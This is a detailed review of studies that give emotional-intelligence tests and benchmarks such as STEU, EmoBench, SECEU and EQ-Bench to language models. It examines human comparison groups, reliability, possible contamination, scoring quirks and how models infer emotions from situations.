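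Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave the STEU to 11 models and compared them with a human average of 71%. GPT-4o scored 80%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%, while the smallest models were near or below the 20% expected from guessing. Williams and Rosman conclude that large models consistently outperformed people, but only GPT-4o was clearly ahead of the human average. The comparison is also shaky because the 71% comes from 118 psychology students in Sydney who took a modified version of the test. According to MacCann, Pearce and Roberts (2011), in *Emotional Intelligence as Assessed by Situational Judgment and Emotion Recognition Tests*, that version had 25 of the original questions, chosen because they worked well statistically, and 15 new ones about sadness, anger and fear. It is unclear whether it was easier or harder than the test the models took.

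In the same paper, three models got perfect scores on a set of stories about white lies, double bluffs, persuasion and misunderstandings. Williams and Rosman report that these models beat "even the most capable human group". The human groups in that comparison were all children aged 12 or under, and the most capable was a group of 46 eight-year-olds.

The human figure for the STEM looks the least secure of the five. The original sample averaged 52%, but the new participants averaged 69% on the short form, which cuts the models' lead from 26 points to 9. Differences in the participants, the forms and the scoring may each explain part of the gap between the two human averages. Schlegel and colleagues treat each answer as right or wrong, whereas Austin describes a version in which experts' ratings give each option a weight. Austin's students averaged 109 points on the 44 questions, so that version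 did not award one mark per correct answer. If the 52% also came from weighted scoring, it is not a percentage of correct answers and is not comparable with the models' 78%.

Reliability is a separate concern. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people who do well on some questions also do well on the others. Alpha normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. Among the new participants, it was 0.41 for the short STEU, 0.48 for the short STEM, 0.49 for GECo Management, 0.57 for GEMOK-Blends and 0.76 for GECo Regulation. Austin found 0.48 for the full STEU and notes that the test's developers had found 0.71 in one study and 0.43 in another.

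An alpha of 0.41 means that luck and the particular choice of questions strongly affect each person's score. The standard error of measurement makes this concrete:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − alpha) = 13 points × √(1 − 0.41) ≈ 10 points

A person who scored 63% on the short STEU could easily have scored 53% or 73% on another set of equally good questions. This does not undermine the finding that models score higher than people on average, because luck mostly cancels out across a group. If anything, luck makes the models' lead look smaller in standard deviations, because it spreads out the human scores. But it does make the scores harder to interpret. If people who answer one STEU question well are only slightly more likely to answer the next one well, the test does not measure a single, clear-cut skill in people, so it is hard to say what skill a high-scoring model has more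 of.

Verbal knowledge probably explains part of the models' scores. MacCann estimated that emotional understanding and management correlate at 0.73 with crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge, especially verbal), and concluded that this kind of emotional intelligence may be one component of it. Schlegel and colleagues found that the new participants' scores on the short STEU correlated at 0.37 with a vocabulary test. For GEMOK-Blends the correlation was 0.18, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 91 people.

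Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this criticism in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*. They argue that a text-only test measures "linguistic affective competence" rather than emotional competence as a whole, which also involves faces, voices, timing and the course of a conversation. They also argue that stories stripped of context may measure the wrong thing. This is a fair reason not to call these scores measures of overall emotional competence. It matters less if the question is only whether a model can infer a feeling from a written account, because the STEU and GEMOK-Blends consist of written accounts.

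### Could the models have seen the answers?

The MSCEIT is a commercial test scored by its publisher. The STEU and STEM are freely available to researchers along with their answer keys, as Austin notes, which is one reason they remain popular. *The Personalization Trap* (2025), for example, uses both to study models that have a profile of the user. Because the tests are freely available, their questions and answers may also have been in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination.

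The second half of the project by Schlegel and colleagues bears on this worry, though less directly than it may seem. After ChatGPT-4 completed a test, the researchers continued the same conversation, told it the correct answers to the questions it had missed, and had it write new questions in the same format. ChatGPT-4 also decided which answers to the new questions were correct. The researchers repeated this for all five tests, producing 105 new questions.

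They then checked whether ChatGPT-4 had merely reworded the old questions. A group of 434 people rated how similar the new scenarios were to the old ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 105 new scenarios, 13 (12%) had a closest match rated 5 or higher. Some of these pairs are close in substance, such as an original STEM question in which Darla is nervous about presenting her work to a group of seniors and a new one in which Laura is nervous about presenting to the company board. But most of the new scenarios were clearly different from any original.

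Finally, 467 people took an original test and its new counterpart. The average score was 62% on the original tests and 63% on the new ones, a statistically equivalent result. The averages hide large differences that happen to cancel out:

| Test | Original version | ChatGPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| STEM (short form) | 69% | 93% |
| STEU (short form) | 63% | 62% |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68% | 47% |
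| GECo Regulation | 54% | 65% |
| GECo Management | 54% | 49% |

The new STEM was so easy that people got nearly everything right. The new GEMOK-Blends was hard, and people rated it less clear than the original. Since ChatGPT-4 wrote the answer key, people's 47% score means they agreed with ChatGPT-4 about the characters' emotions slightly less than half the time. Schlegel and colleagues mention that only a few people chose the "correct" response to several of these questions. It is at least as likely that ChatGPT-4 got those questions wrong as that nearly everyone else did.

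The new STEU matched the original in difficulty but had an alpha of only 0.11, so people's answers to one question barely predicted their answers to the others. The two new scenarios that raters found most similar to an old one show another weakness. In one, Chris feels "a wave of contentment" as he looks at a finished artwork. In the other, Olivia experiences "a sense of fulfillment" on seeing the smiles of children she has helped. Both scenarios name the feeling, so a reader only has to match it to a similar word. The original question they resemble describes only someone who has reached a goal by their own actions.

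These results show that ChatGPT-4 could write usable emotional scenarios that were not copies, though Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the new questions would need the usual piloting before anyone relied on them. The results do not show that the models had not already seen the original questions. ChatGPT-4 was given those questions and their answers when it wrote the new ones, and the researchers did not test the six models on any new questions with answers set by people.

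Several other results suggest that memory is not the main explanation. ChatGPT-4 got 28% of the STEU wrong, which is unlikely if it had memorised the key, although partial memory could still have raised its score. Elyoseph and colleagues wrote five new scenes in the style of the LEAS, and ChatGPT scored 24 out of 25 on them. Vzorin and colleagues chose the Russian edition of the MSCEIT partly because its questions were less likely to be in the training data. GPT-4 still scored about 1.5 standard deviations above average on understanding emotions, close to the six models' average of 1.4 on the freely available STEU.

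The best-controlled evidence comes from a test of social judgment, not emotion. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) used a teamwork test whose answer key was not public. Test-takers read descriptions of 12 difficult situations and choose the best and worst of four possible actions for each. The key is based on ratings by 109 experts. Scores range from −24 to +24, and guessing gives 0 on average. Five chatbots took the test ten times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Copilot 17.5, the assistant from you.com 16.8, ChatGPT 14.5 and Gemini 13.9. A comparison group of 276 applicants for pilot training averaged 14.2. They had a strong incentive to do well, and applicants like them tend to score higher on such tests than the general population.

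When the chatbots could not have known the answer key and the applicants were trying hard, three of the five chatbots clearly outscored the applicants and two scored about the same. The average lead was roughly 0.7 of the applicants' standard deviation, smaller than any of the leads over the original samples in the 2025 study. Part of the larger gaps in that study may have come from who was tested, though the tests also differ in content.

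Mittelstädt and colleagues also found that questions that were hard for people tended to be hard for chatbots, with a correlation of 0.46. Schlegel and colleagues found the same correlation across their 105 questions, and suggest that people and models may be using the cues in the stories in similar ways. That is possible, but badly written questions, or questions with a doubtful key, would also be hard for both. A correlation of 0.46 also means that a question's difficulty for people accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its difficulty for models. On some questions, people and chatbots differed sharply. In one of the 12 teamwork situations, 59% of the applicants picked the best action, while none of the five chatbots picked it in any of their 50 attempts.

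## What do benchmarks built for language models measure?

Since 2023, researchers have also written tests with language models in mind, including EmoBench, SECEU and EQ-Bench. EmoBench uses multiple-choice questions, while in SECEU and EQ-Bench the model rates how strongly a character feels each of several emotions.

### How EmoBench works

Sabour and colleagues built EmoBench because they thought existing datasets were too easy to answer by association. A typical item pairs "I broke up with my girlfriend" with the label "sad", which a model can get right just because break-ups and sadness often appear together in text. Datasets that also ask for the cause of an emotion have a similar weakness, since the cause is a phrase in the text. For "I'm getting married soon", the model only has to copy "getting married".

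Most datasets associate losing things with sadness. An alternative is to vary what an event means to the person. A man who loses a shirt will hardly care if he was about to throw it out, but he will be devastated if it was a gift from a relative who has died. A good question leaves out that the shirt is precious, so the reader has to work that out from where it came from before inferring the emotion.

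GPT-4 drafted some stories at first, but its drafts named the emotions and their causes outright. The researchers kept the drafts only as a source of topics and wrote the stories themselves. They produced 121 stories with one to three characters each, and because each character can have a separate question, these gave 200 questions about understanding emotions. The questions fall into four categories (the paper's percentages imply the number in each):

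| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex emotions | 49 | After a day of bad luck, Jamie drops his ice cream and laughs hysterically. He is frustrated, not amused. |
| Personal beliefs and experiences | 56 | Anna, whose culture considers lateness rude, is late to meet Jonah, whose culture does not. She is embarrassed and he is unbothered. |
| Perspective taking | 67 | Someone criticises a painting without knowing that their brother painted it. They feel disgust at the painting, not embarrassment. |
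| Emotional cues | 28 | Someone sighs, which could mean relief or annoyance. |

The questions on emotional cues resemble emotion recognition, since the reader has to interpret a sigh or a red face. The other three categories depend much more on what the character knows, believes or values.

Each of the 200 questions has two parts, and a model must get both right to get credit. In an example from the instructions for human participants, the narrator and James, who are best friends and colleagues, compete for an employee award, and James wins. The participant first chooses among six pairs of emotions, such as "Disappointment & Admiration" or "Pride & Remorse", and then among six explanations. A participant who picks the right pair but the explanation that the boss was biased gets no credit.

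Scores look lower than they would on an ordinary test because a model must get both the emotion and the cause right. A model that chose the right emotion 77% of the time and, independently, the right cause 77% of the time would score only about 59%.

The other half of EmoBench, 200 questions on "emotional application", is about what to do or say in an emotional situation. In one, Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. Models tended to choose an apology and a promise to improve, whereas Sabour and colleagues think gentle humour suits a friend's teasing better. These questions measure skill at managing emotions more than at inferring them, and they are easier to guess, since random answers would be right 24% of the time.

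Language models sometimes favour an option because of its position in the list, so Sabour and colleagues presented each question with its options in four different orders. They ran each model five times per order, or 20 times per question, and used its most frequent answer for each order. The final score is the average accuracy over the four orders.

Taking the majority of five attempts can change a model's score. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. The majority will be right 68% of the time. If the model is right in only 40% of its attempts, the majority will be right 32% of the time. EmoBench therefore scores the model's usual answer, whereas the people in the comparison group answered each question once.

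### EmoBench scores in 2024 and since

GPT-4 scored far higher than the other models in the original study. In English it scored 60% on understanding and 76% on application, while GPT-3.5 scored 33% and 61%. GPT-4 did best on complex emotions (72%) and emotional cues (71%) and worst on perspective taking (50%). Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, left GPT-4's scores almost unchanged and lowered those of many smaller models.

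Sabour and colleagues concluded that a considerable gap remained between the best model and the average person, although GPT-4 came close to the average on application. The human average came from 48 of the 70 people who registered, with 12 for each combination of language and task. All were at least 21 and had to answer six EmoBench questions correctly to take part. Someone who agrees with the answer key 90% of the time would pass that screening about 53% of the time, compared with about 12% for someone who agrees 70% of the time. The average therefore describes people who had already shown that they agreed with the answer key, and an unscreened group would probably have scored lower.

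In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report EmoBench scores for newer models as part of evaluating a method for training emotional support chatbots.

| Model | Understanding | Application | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 3% | 24% | Sabour and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | 18% | 56% | Sabour and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 61% | Sabour and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 76% | Sabour and colleagues |
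| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 67% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3 32B | 43% | 70% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 73% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55% | 73% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 74% | Zhang and colleagues |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came out two years after GPT-4 and is much more capable in general, yet their scores are nearly the same. Differences in procedure may explain some of this. The GPT-4 figures are for English only, and if the newer ones combine English and Chinese, the comparable GPT-4 scores would be about 57% on understanding and 75% on application. Gemini 2.5 Pro would still be only five points ahead on the first and level on the second. Stronger models have appeared since, so the table probably understates what the best current models can do.

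The questions themselves may also explain some of the slow progress. In one, a person with a fear of heights finds the elevator out of order, takes the stairs to the top floor of a tall building and considers it "a nice little exercise". Models tended to answer "fear", which the answer key counts as wrong. The other options were excitement, disapproval and nervousness, so the intended answer is presumably "excitement", an odd word for someone pleased to get some exercise. A question like this can lower a good model's score. Other questions are much clearer. In one, a teacher gives an F as the highest mark, so a student who gets an F should feel proud, but models tended to answer "disappointment".

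The application questions now do little to separate models. Qwen2.5 7B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored 69% on them, five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. The understanding questions still separate the two, with Qwen scoring 34% and Gemini 62%. The flat scores make it unlikely that newer models have memorised the answers, although the questions have been public since 2024. A successor, *EmoBench-M* (2025), adds video and audio to the text.

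### SECEU and the meaning of "EQ"

*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU), a test with 40 short stories. For each story, the test-taker divides ten points among four emotions the character might feel. In one story, a student's model plane crashes a minute after take-off, and when she inspects it she finds a part she could improve.

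The answer key is the average response of 541 university students aged 17 to 30. For the plane story, the averages were 3.56 for expectant, 3.09 for excited, 1.78 for joyful and 1.57 for frustrated. The score for each story is the Euclidean distance between the test-taker's four numbers and the students' averages, which is the square root of the sum of the four squared differences. A lower distance is better. The students' own average distance was 2.79, with a standard deviation of 0.822.

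Wang and colleagues then converted the distances to an IQ-style scale like the MSCEIT's (average 100, standard deviation 15). The published numbers fit this formula:

EQ = 100 + 15 × (2.79 − distance) / 0.822

GPT-4's average distance was 1.89, which gives an EQ of about 116 (the paper reports 117, presumably because of rounding). GPT-4 was closer to the students' average than 89% of the students were. The "EQ" therefore measures how typical GPT-4's ratings were of a group of students, mostly in their early twenties, not how well GPT-4 perceives or manages emotions.

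The scoring also rewards caution, because averaging many people's answers cancels out strong opinions in opposite directions and leaves a fairly even result. A test-taker who ignores the plane story and gives every emotion 2.5 points has a distance of 1.69. One who correctly sees that "expectant" and "excited" are the top two emotions and gives them 7 and 3 points has a much worse distance of 4.18. For the other story printed in the paper, about a woman with a tumour that doctors are unlikely to cure, the even answer has a distance of 1.12. Its average for the two stories is 1.40, which is better than GPT-4's average over the whole test and equal to the best student's. The other 38 stories may have less even averages, but the test's results need careful interpretation if an answer that ignores the story can do this well on even two of them.

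This may also help explain why SECEU has a Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, of 0.94, compared with 0.41 to 0.76 for the tests that Schlegel and colleagues gave to new participants. People who habitually spread their points will do fairly well on nearly every story, and people who habitually concentrate them will do badly, so each person's scores would be consistent across the test even if both groups understood the stories equally well.

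Wang and colleagues also examined whether the same stories were hard for models and people. GPT-4's pattern of difficulty correlated with the students' at 0.28. Koala, a small model with an EQ of 83, had a correlation of 0.43, while Babbage, with an EQ of 100, had −0.12. Wang and colleagues concluded that models such as Babbage probably reach their scores by a different mechanism from people's. This is possible, but an individual student's pattern correlated with the group's at only 0.20 on average, so the group's pattern is a weak standard for judging either models or individual people.

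### EQ-Bench: rating the emotions in a dialogue

Paech (2023) introduced EQ-Bench later the same year. In each of its 60 English questions, the model reads a dialogue and rates how intensely one of the characters feels each of four emotions at the end. Paech chose the reference ratings, whereas SECEU uses the average of a crowd's ratings.

The scoring is simpler than SECEU's. The program scales the model's four ratings so that they add up to ten, as the reference ratings do, and then sums the absolute differences between each rating and its reference. The score for the question is ten minus this sum.

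In an invented example, a character has just lost an argument, and the reference ratings are 6 for humiliated, 3 for angry, 1 for relieved and 0 for amused. A model answers 8, 8, 2 and 2, which add up to 20, so the program halves them to 4, 4, 1 and 1. The differences from the reference are 2, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 4, so the model scores 6 out of 10. A model that gave all four emotions the same rating would end up with 2.5 for each, and its differences of 3.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 would add up to 8, for a score of 2.

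A model that spreads its points evenly across the emotions does badly on EQ-Bench because the reference ratings are uneven. Random answers score about zero on average, and a model can score below zero on a question if it puts its points on the wrong emotions. This gives EQ-Bench a clearer scale than SECEU, but the benchmark relies heavily on one author's judgment of how humiliated a character is. The project has since moved to role-played conversations that another model judges, and its website lists the original version as "Legacy".

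### Is emotional inference a separate skill?

Across the models that Paech tested, EQ-Bench scores correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in academic and professional subjects. MMLU scores therefore account for about 94% of the variation in these models' EQ-Bench scores. Paech writes that the two tests may capture "similar aspects of broad intelligence".

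In people, MacCann estimated the correlation between emotional ability and acquired knowledge at 0.73. But models differ from one another much more than psychology students do, and a wider range of ability raises correlations. If the models' MMLU scores had varied only a third as much, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation for models would have been about 0.80. It is therefore unclear whether emotional and general ability are more closely linked in models than in people.

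A high correlation also does not show that the two tests measure the same thing. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Similarly, larger models with more training data tend to do better on most tasks, so almost any two good tests will rank them in a similar order. The evidence for a separate skill would be stronger if training could improve emotional inference without improving general ability, or if equally capable models differed widely in emotional inference.

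Several researchers have tried such training. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one language model played people in need of support, and another scored how well each reply met their needs. Training raised Qwen3 8B's score on a benchmark of supportive conversations from 13.3 to 41.5, but its EmoBench understanding score rose only from 31% to 38%. The 32B version, which is four times as large, scored 43% without special training. *RLVER* (2025), from a team at Tencent, reports a larger gain in conversation. Training raised Qwen2.5 7B from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional dialogue and largely preserved its ability in maths and coding.

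These results are good evidence that a model's manner in emotional conversation can change a great deal while its general ability stays about the same. They are much weaker evidence that the ability to infer emotions from a story is separate from general ability. Emotional training improved that inference only slightly, and a larger model without such training did better.

Sreedar, Pillay and Patade (2026), in *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*, trained small models more directly on inference. They generated over 3,000 artificial multiple-choice questions in the style of EmoBench, with explanations of the answers. Mistral 7B improved from 10.5% to 20.5% on understanding and from 40.5% to 60.0% on application. Its initial understanding score was slightly below the 11.5% a model would get by always choosing the most common answer, so part of the gain may come from learning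 how to handle this kind of question. The trained model still scored well below GPT-3.5 on understanding.

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* makes the most direct case for separate skills. It compares nine models, including GPT-5, on FACET's 480 items in English and Chinese, and concludes that emotional skills do not improve uniformly with general intelligence or model size. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the two highest averages on questions with fixed answers in both languages. But when judges compared the models' replies in emotional conversations, GPT-5 came eighth in English and last in Chinese. Like the training results, this large gap separates conversation from everything else, but it does not show that emotional inference is separate from general ability.

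FACET's questions on "emotion prediction" seem closest to emotional inference. In English, GPT-5 scored 55%, while two other strong reasoning models, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, scored 39% and 32%. In Chinese the gap was smaller, with GPT-5 at 56%, Grok 4 at 53% and DeepSeek R1 at 48%. A model that was good at reasoning in general but poor at inferring emotions should do badly in both languages, so the English results more likely reflect the wording of the questions, chance or the models' command of emotional English.

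## Can models reason from a situation to an emotion and back?

Most questions in these tests require forward inference, from a situation to an emotion. Two studies also had language models reason backwards, from an emotion to its cause. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that models seem to have acquired a conceptual understanding of emotions, while Yeo and Jaidka conclude that models mostly rely on shortcuts.

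### One story, 32 questions

Gandhi and colleagues start from a causal template in which an outcome and two appraisals together cause an emotion. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, had already sorted the inferences people make about emotions into types, such as predicting a reaction to an event and reasoning back to an unseen cause. Gandhi and colleagues use the template to turn several of these types into test questions.

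A language model fills in the template. For each background story it writes two opposite versions of each appraisal and two possible outcomes. It does not have to judge how anyone feels, because the emotion follows from appraisal theory. For Amy, the student with two college applications, the result is eight scenarios:

| Amy wants | Amy believes | Amy gets into | Amy feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| State college | She has influence | State college | Joyful |
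| State college | She has influence | Private college | Frustrated |
| State college | It is mostly random | State college | Grateful |
| State college | It is mostly random | Private college | Disappointed |
| Private college | She has influence | State college | Frustrated |
| Private college | She has influence | Private college | Joyful |
| Private college | It is mostly random | State college | Disappointed |
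| Private college | It is mostly random | Private college | Grateful |

The researchers make each question by hiding one column of a row and asking for the missing value. Hiding the last column gives a forward question with four options, and hiding any other column gives a backward question with two. Eight rows and four columns give 32 questions.

Each outcome contains one acceptance and one rejection, and each occurs equally often with a happy and an unhappy Amy. Merely associating "accepted" with joy therefore doesn't help a model answer correctly.

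Ten background stories vary goals and control in this way. Another ten vary whether the character considers the outcome safe and whether they expected it. Each story has 32 text questions and 32 more that add a computer-generated face, for a total of 1,280 across the 20 stories. Answers came from 567 participants, and the majority answer to each question counts as correct. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then answered the questions with and without chain-of-thought prompting. The test is less varied than a reader might expect from 1,280 questions, because they all come from 20 stories.

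### Where the models matched people

The table shows how often people and models chose the majority answer on the text-only questions. A dash marks results that the paper gives only in a chart.

| Stories | Question asks for | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and control | Emotion | 25% | 64% | Claude 62% |
| Goals and control | Outcome | 50% | 92% | Claude 87%, GPT-4 81% |
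| Goals and control | Goal | 50% | 86% | GPT-4 89%, Gemini 80% |
| Goals and control | Control | 50% | 73% | Claude 87% |
| Safety and expectedness | Emotion | 25% | 69% | – |
| Safety and expectedness | Outcome | 50% | 76% | GPT-4 90%, Claude 89% |
| Safety and expectedness | Safety | 50% | 70% | Claude 61% |
| Safety and expectedness | Expectedness | 50% | 75% | – |

The models most clearly outscored people on questions where people often disagreed with one another, which makes the average person easier to beat. On questions about outcomes, for example, GPT-4 scored well above people in the safety stories, where people agreed 76% of the time, and well below them in the goal stories, where they agreed 92% of the time. In an early abstract, Gandhi and colleagues called the models "superhuman" in some conditions, but the word is not in the current version.

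The eight scenarios also show that some of the backward questions need little knowledge of particular emotions. To work out which college Amy wanted, a reader needs to know only which one admitted her and whether her feeling is pleasant, not whether she is joyful or grateful. The same is true of questions about the outcome. High scores on these questions are good evidence that a model can combine a goal, a result and a mood, but not that it can tell similar emotions apart.

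The control questions do require that finer distinction, because a reader has to know that joy and frustration go with having influence, while gratitude and disappointment go with luck. Claude did much better than the average person on these questions, but a reader who knows the theory can answer them from the emotion word alone.

Claude's 61% on safety is its weakest result, 11 points above guessing. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. The theory assigns "surprised" to someone who is unexpectedly safe, so a backward question can describe a character as surprised and ask whether they think they are safe, even though surprise fits either answer. But people saw the same wording and agreed 70% of the time.

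The size of the gap is also uncertain. Ten stories with eight scenarios each give 80 questions about safety, so a score of 61% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Gandhi and colleagues report a much narrower interval, from 58% to 63%, probably because they count each participant's answer as a separate observation. But a second analysis, which compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread among people, also found that the models had more trouble with safety and expectedness than with goals and control.

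Adding a face raised agreement with the majority by 8.9 percentage points on average. This is unsurprising for questions about the emotion, because the face displays the emotion that the theory assigned, which makes the task partly recognition. But Claude's score on outcomes in the goal stories fell from 87% to 73% when it also saw a face.

### How much does step-by-step reasoning help?

Chain-of-thought prompting raised agreement with the majority by 6.9 percentage points across all models and questions. On questions about goals, for example, GPT-4 rose from 71% to 89% and Gemini from 74% to 80%. Claude reportedly rose from 69% to 88%, but the confidence interval given for the 88% is 75% to 80%, so one of those numbers must be wrong. Without the prompting, all three models scored well below people's 86% on these questions.

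This gain does not seem to extend to all emotion tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting brought no such improvement on EmoBench. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026), which covers eight basic emotions, reports that the prompting lowered the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.505 to 0.472 and made little difference to Gemma 2 9B. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) found that it did not help models predict the emotion words people had used about themselves. Three Gemma 2 models also became worse at following instructions, with the share of their answers in the required format falling from 99.9% to 76%.

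A plausible explanation is that the questions about Amy's goal are logic puzzles. A model has to recognize that she is unhappy and that the state college admitted her, then conclude that she wanted the other one. Writing out the reasoning helps with definite steps like these, but it helps less when the model has to choose between "anxious" and "overwhelmed", and a small model may make mistakes as it writes.

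### How people reason about a game show

Yeo and Jaidka adapted their test from research on people, which helps in judging what a good answer would look like. In the British game show *Golden Balls*, two players each secretly choose to split or steal a sum of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. The players usually promise beforehand that they will split. The game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game theory problem in which each player is tempted to betray the other.

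*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a three-step computer model of how observers predict the emotions of players in a game, such as John and Bill playing for $10,000.

First, it infers from John's choice what he probably values and expects. It uses Bayes' rule, as Amy's friend did:

P(values, expectations | choice) ∝ P(choice | values, expectations) × P(values, expectations)

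John might care about money, not ending up worse off than Bill, not taking more than his share, and how the audience will see him. If he splits, the model infers that he is less interested in money and more confident that Bill will split too.

Second, the model works out how John would appraise the result. It compares what he got with what he expected and with what he would have got if he or Bill had chosen differently. Suppose, for illustration, that John splits, believing there is an 80% chance that Bill will too, but Bill steals. John expected $4,000 on average and got nothing. He would have had $5,000 if Bill had split, but still nothing if he had stolen too. On money alone, he has good reason to be disappointed but none to regret his choice. The full model makes the same comparisons for fairness and reputation, where he may well wish he had not let Bill make a fool of him.

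Third, the model converts these appraisals into ratings of 20 emotions. It learned the conversion from the predictions of 554 people. The researchers then tested it on the predictions of another 1,512 people about 20 players, each introduced with a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". The model's agreement with these observers was 0.854, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.762 when the researchers removed the first step, and to 0.663 when the model took only money into account. Money alone was not enough because people expected a player who split and took half to feel about as much joy as one who stole and took everything.

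The model was much worse at predicting how observers' expectations would differ between players. Agreement on these differences was only 0.439, though it was about 0.1 for both reduced versions. The observers often disagreed with each other about how a particular player would react.

Houlihan and colleagues set out to reproduce observers' predictions of the players' emotions, not the emotions themselves. Observers can be badly wrong when they infer the outcome of this game from a player's expression. In *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022) showed 93 people silent five-second clips of real players learning the result, and asked them which of the four outcomes had occurred. They were right 36.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. When both players had stolen, people were right only 15.9% of the time and mostly thought the players had shared the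 money. So people are a reasonable standard for inferring emotions from situations in this game, but a poor one for inferring situations from expressions alone.

### The same game as a test for models

Yeo and Jaidka turned the game into text and added two settings with the same structure, a business deal between rival firms and a couple who each decide whether to commit or disappear. Each vignette states what both people chose. It may also state whether the main character thinks the outcome is fair and whom he considers responsible. The four outcomes, three versions of the fairness sentence (fair, unfair or nothing) and four of the responsibility sentence (himself, the other person, both or nothing) make 48 combinations. Three settings with three wordings each bring the total to 432 forward vignettes.

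The model picks the character's most likely emotion from six: happiness, regret, disappointment, relief, anger and pride. It then rates how strongly he feels each one. The answer key comes from appraisal theory. Four models took the test, three of them small:

- Gemma 7B: 57.9%
- o3-mini: 55.6%
- Mistral 7B: 54.0%
- Llama 3.1 8B: 52.0%

Guessing would give about 17% if each vignette has one correct answer.

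The 150 backward prompts leave out the outcome and the appraisals and give only the emotion, for example that John felt very angry. The model has to infer what the two players chose and how John saw the result.

Yeo and Jaidka conclude that the models mostly behave like System 1, psychology's term for fast, automatic thinking, rather than the slow, deliberate System 2. Their evidence is that some models, Gemma especially, gave high anger ratings whenever a vignette described the outcome as unfair, whatever had happened. The models also linked both anger and disappointment to the same outcome, in which John splits and Bill steals, and gave little weight to who was responsible.

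### Does the evidence show that models take shortcuts?

The link between unfairness and anger is weaker evidence than it seems. The vignette states that John *thinks* the outcome is unfair, and in appraisal theory a person's view of an event produces the emotion, so a model that predicts anger from John's view is partly following the theory. Anger is a suspicious answer when John has stolen the whole $10,000 and still thinks the outcome is unfair. Guilt seems a better guess, but it is not among the six options. Yeo and Jaidka did not collect human answers, so we cannot tell what a sensible reader would have said.

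Their statistics are also evidence against simple word association. For most emotions, the effect of the fairness sentence on the models' ratings depended on the outcome. A model that only connected "unfair" to "angry" would not show this pattern.

The confusion of anger with disappointment may not be a mistake. Yeo and Jaidka's table of theoretical predictions assigns anger, disappointment and regret to the outcome in which John splits and Bill steals, so a model that links all three to this outcome agrees with the table. Houlihan and colleagues found that people also expect a betrayed player to feel disappointment, along with envy and contempt. Yeo and Jaidka find it interesting that models rarely inferred that both players had stolen. But disappointment is the only one of the six emotions that fits that outcome in their table, and it fits Bill's betrayal equally well.

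The table conflicts with human judgment about regret, which it predicts only for a player who has split. In the 2023 experiments, when the opponent stole, observers expected more regret from a player who had also stolen than from one who had split. A model that agreed with the observers would presumably lose marks.

The table also lists several emotions for most outcomes, and it is not clear how answers were scored in those cases. If any of the listed emotions counted as correct, random guessing would score 37.5%, and the models' 52–58% would be much less impressive.

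The finding about responsibility is harder to explain away. Anger should be greatest when John has split, Bill has stolen and John mainly blames Bill, but the models' ratings did not show this. Checks showed that the models had understood the appraisal sentences, so they seem not to have used that information in their ratings. A partial explanation is that Bill's theft already makes it obvious who is to blame. The backward results on responsibility are less reliable, because the printed question about John's own responsibility offers "mainly", "slightly" and "very" responsible but no option for "not responsible".

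The System 1 explanation also predicts that slower reasoning should help. Yeo and Jaidka did not test chain-of-thought prompting, but o3-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem before it answers, did no better than Gemma 7B. With only 432 vignettes, the two-point gap could easily be chance. Yeo and Jaidka suggest that o3-mini's training for science and mathematics may have made it less suited to emotional reasoning. Another possibility is that the answer key limited all four models' scores, which would explain why such different models scored within six points of one another. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same series on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. The reasoning models did better on one, worse on another and had mixed results on the third, so more deliberation does not reliably improve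 this kind of inference.

The study gives fair evidence that some small models overweight one cue and underweight another. It gives little evidence about whether models in general reason quickly or slowly, which is hard to tell from final answers.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results on forward inference are closer than their conclusions suggest. Claude scored 62% on the emotion questions by Gandhi and colleagues, about halfway from chance (25%) to a perfect score. Gemma scored 58% on Yeo and Jaidka's vignettes, also about halfway from chance, which is 17% assuming one correct answer per vignette. Claude's score looked human-like to Gandhi and colleagues because people scored only 64% on the same questions. Yeo and Jaidka had no human score for comparison, so Gemma seemed to be struggling.

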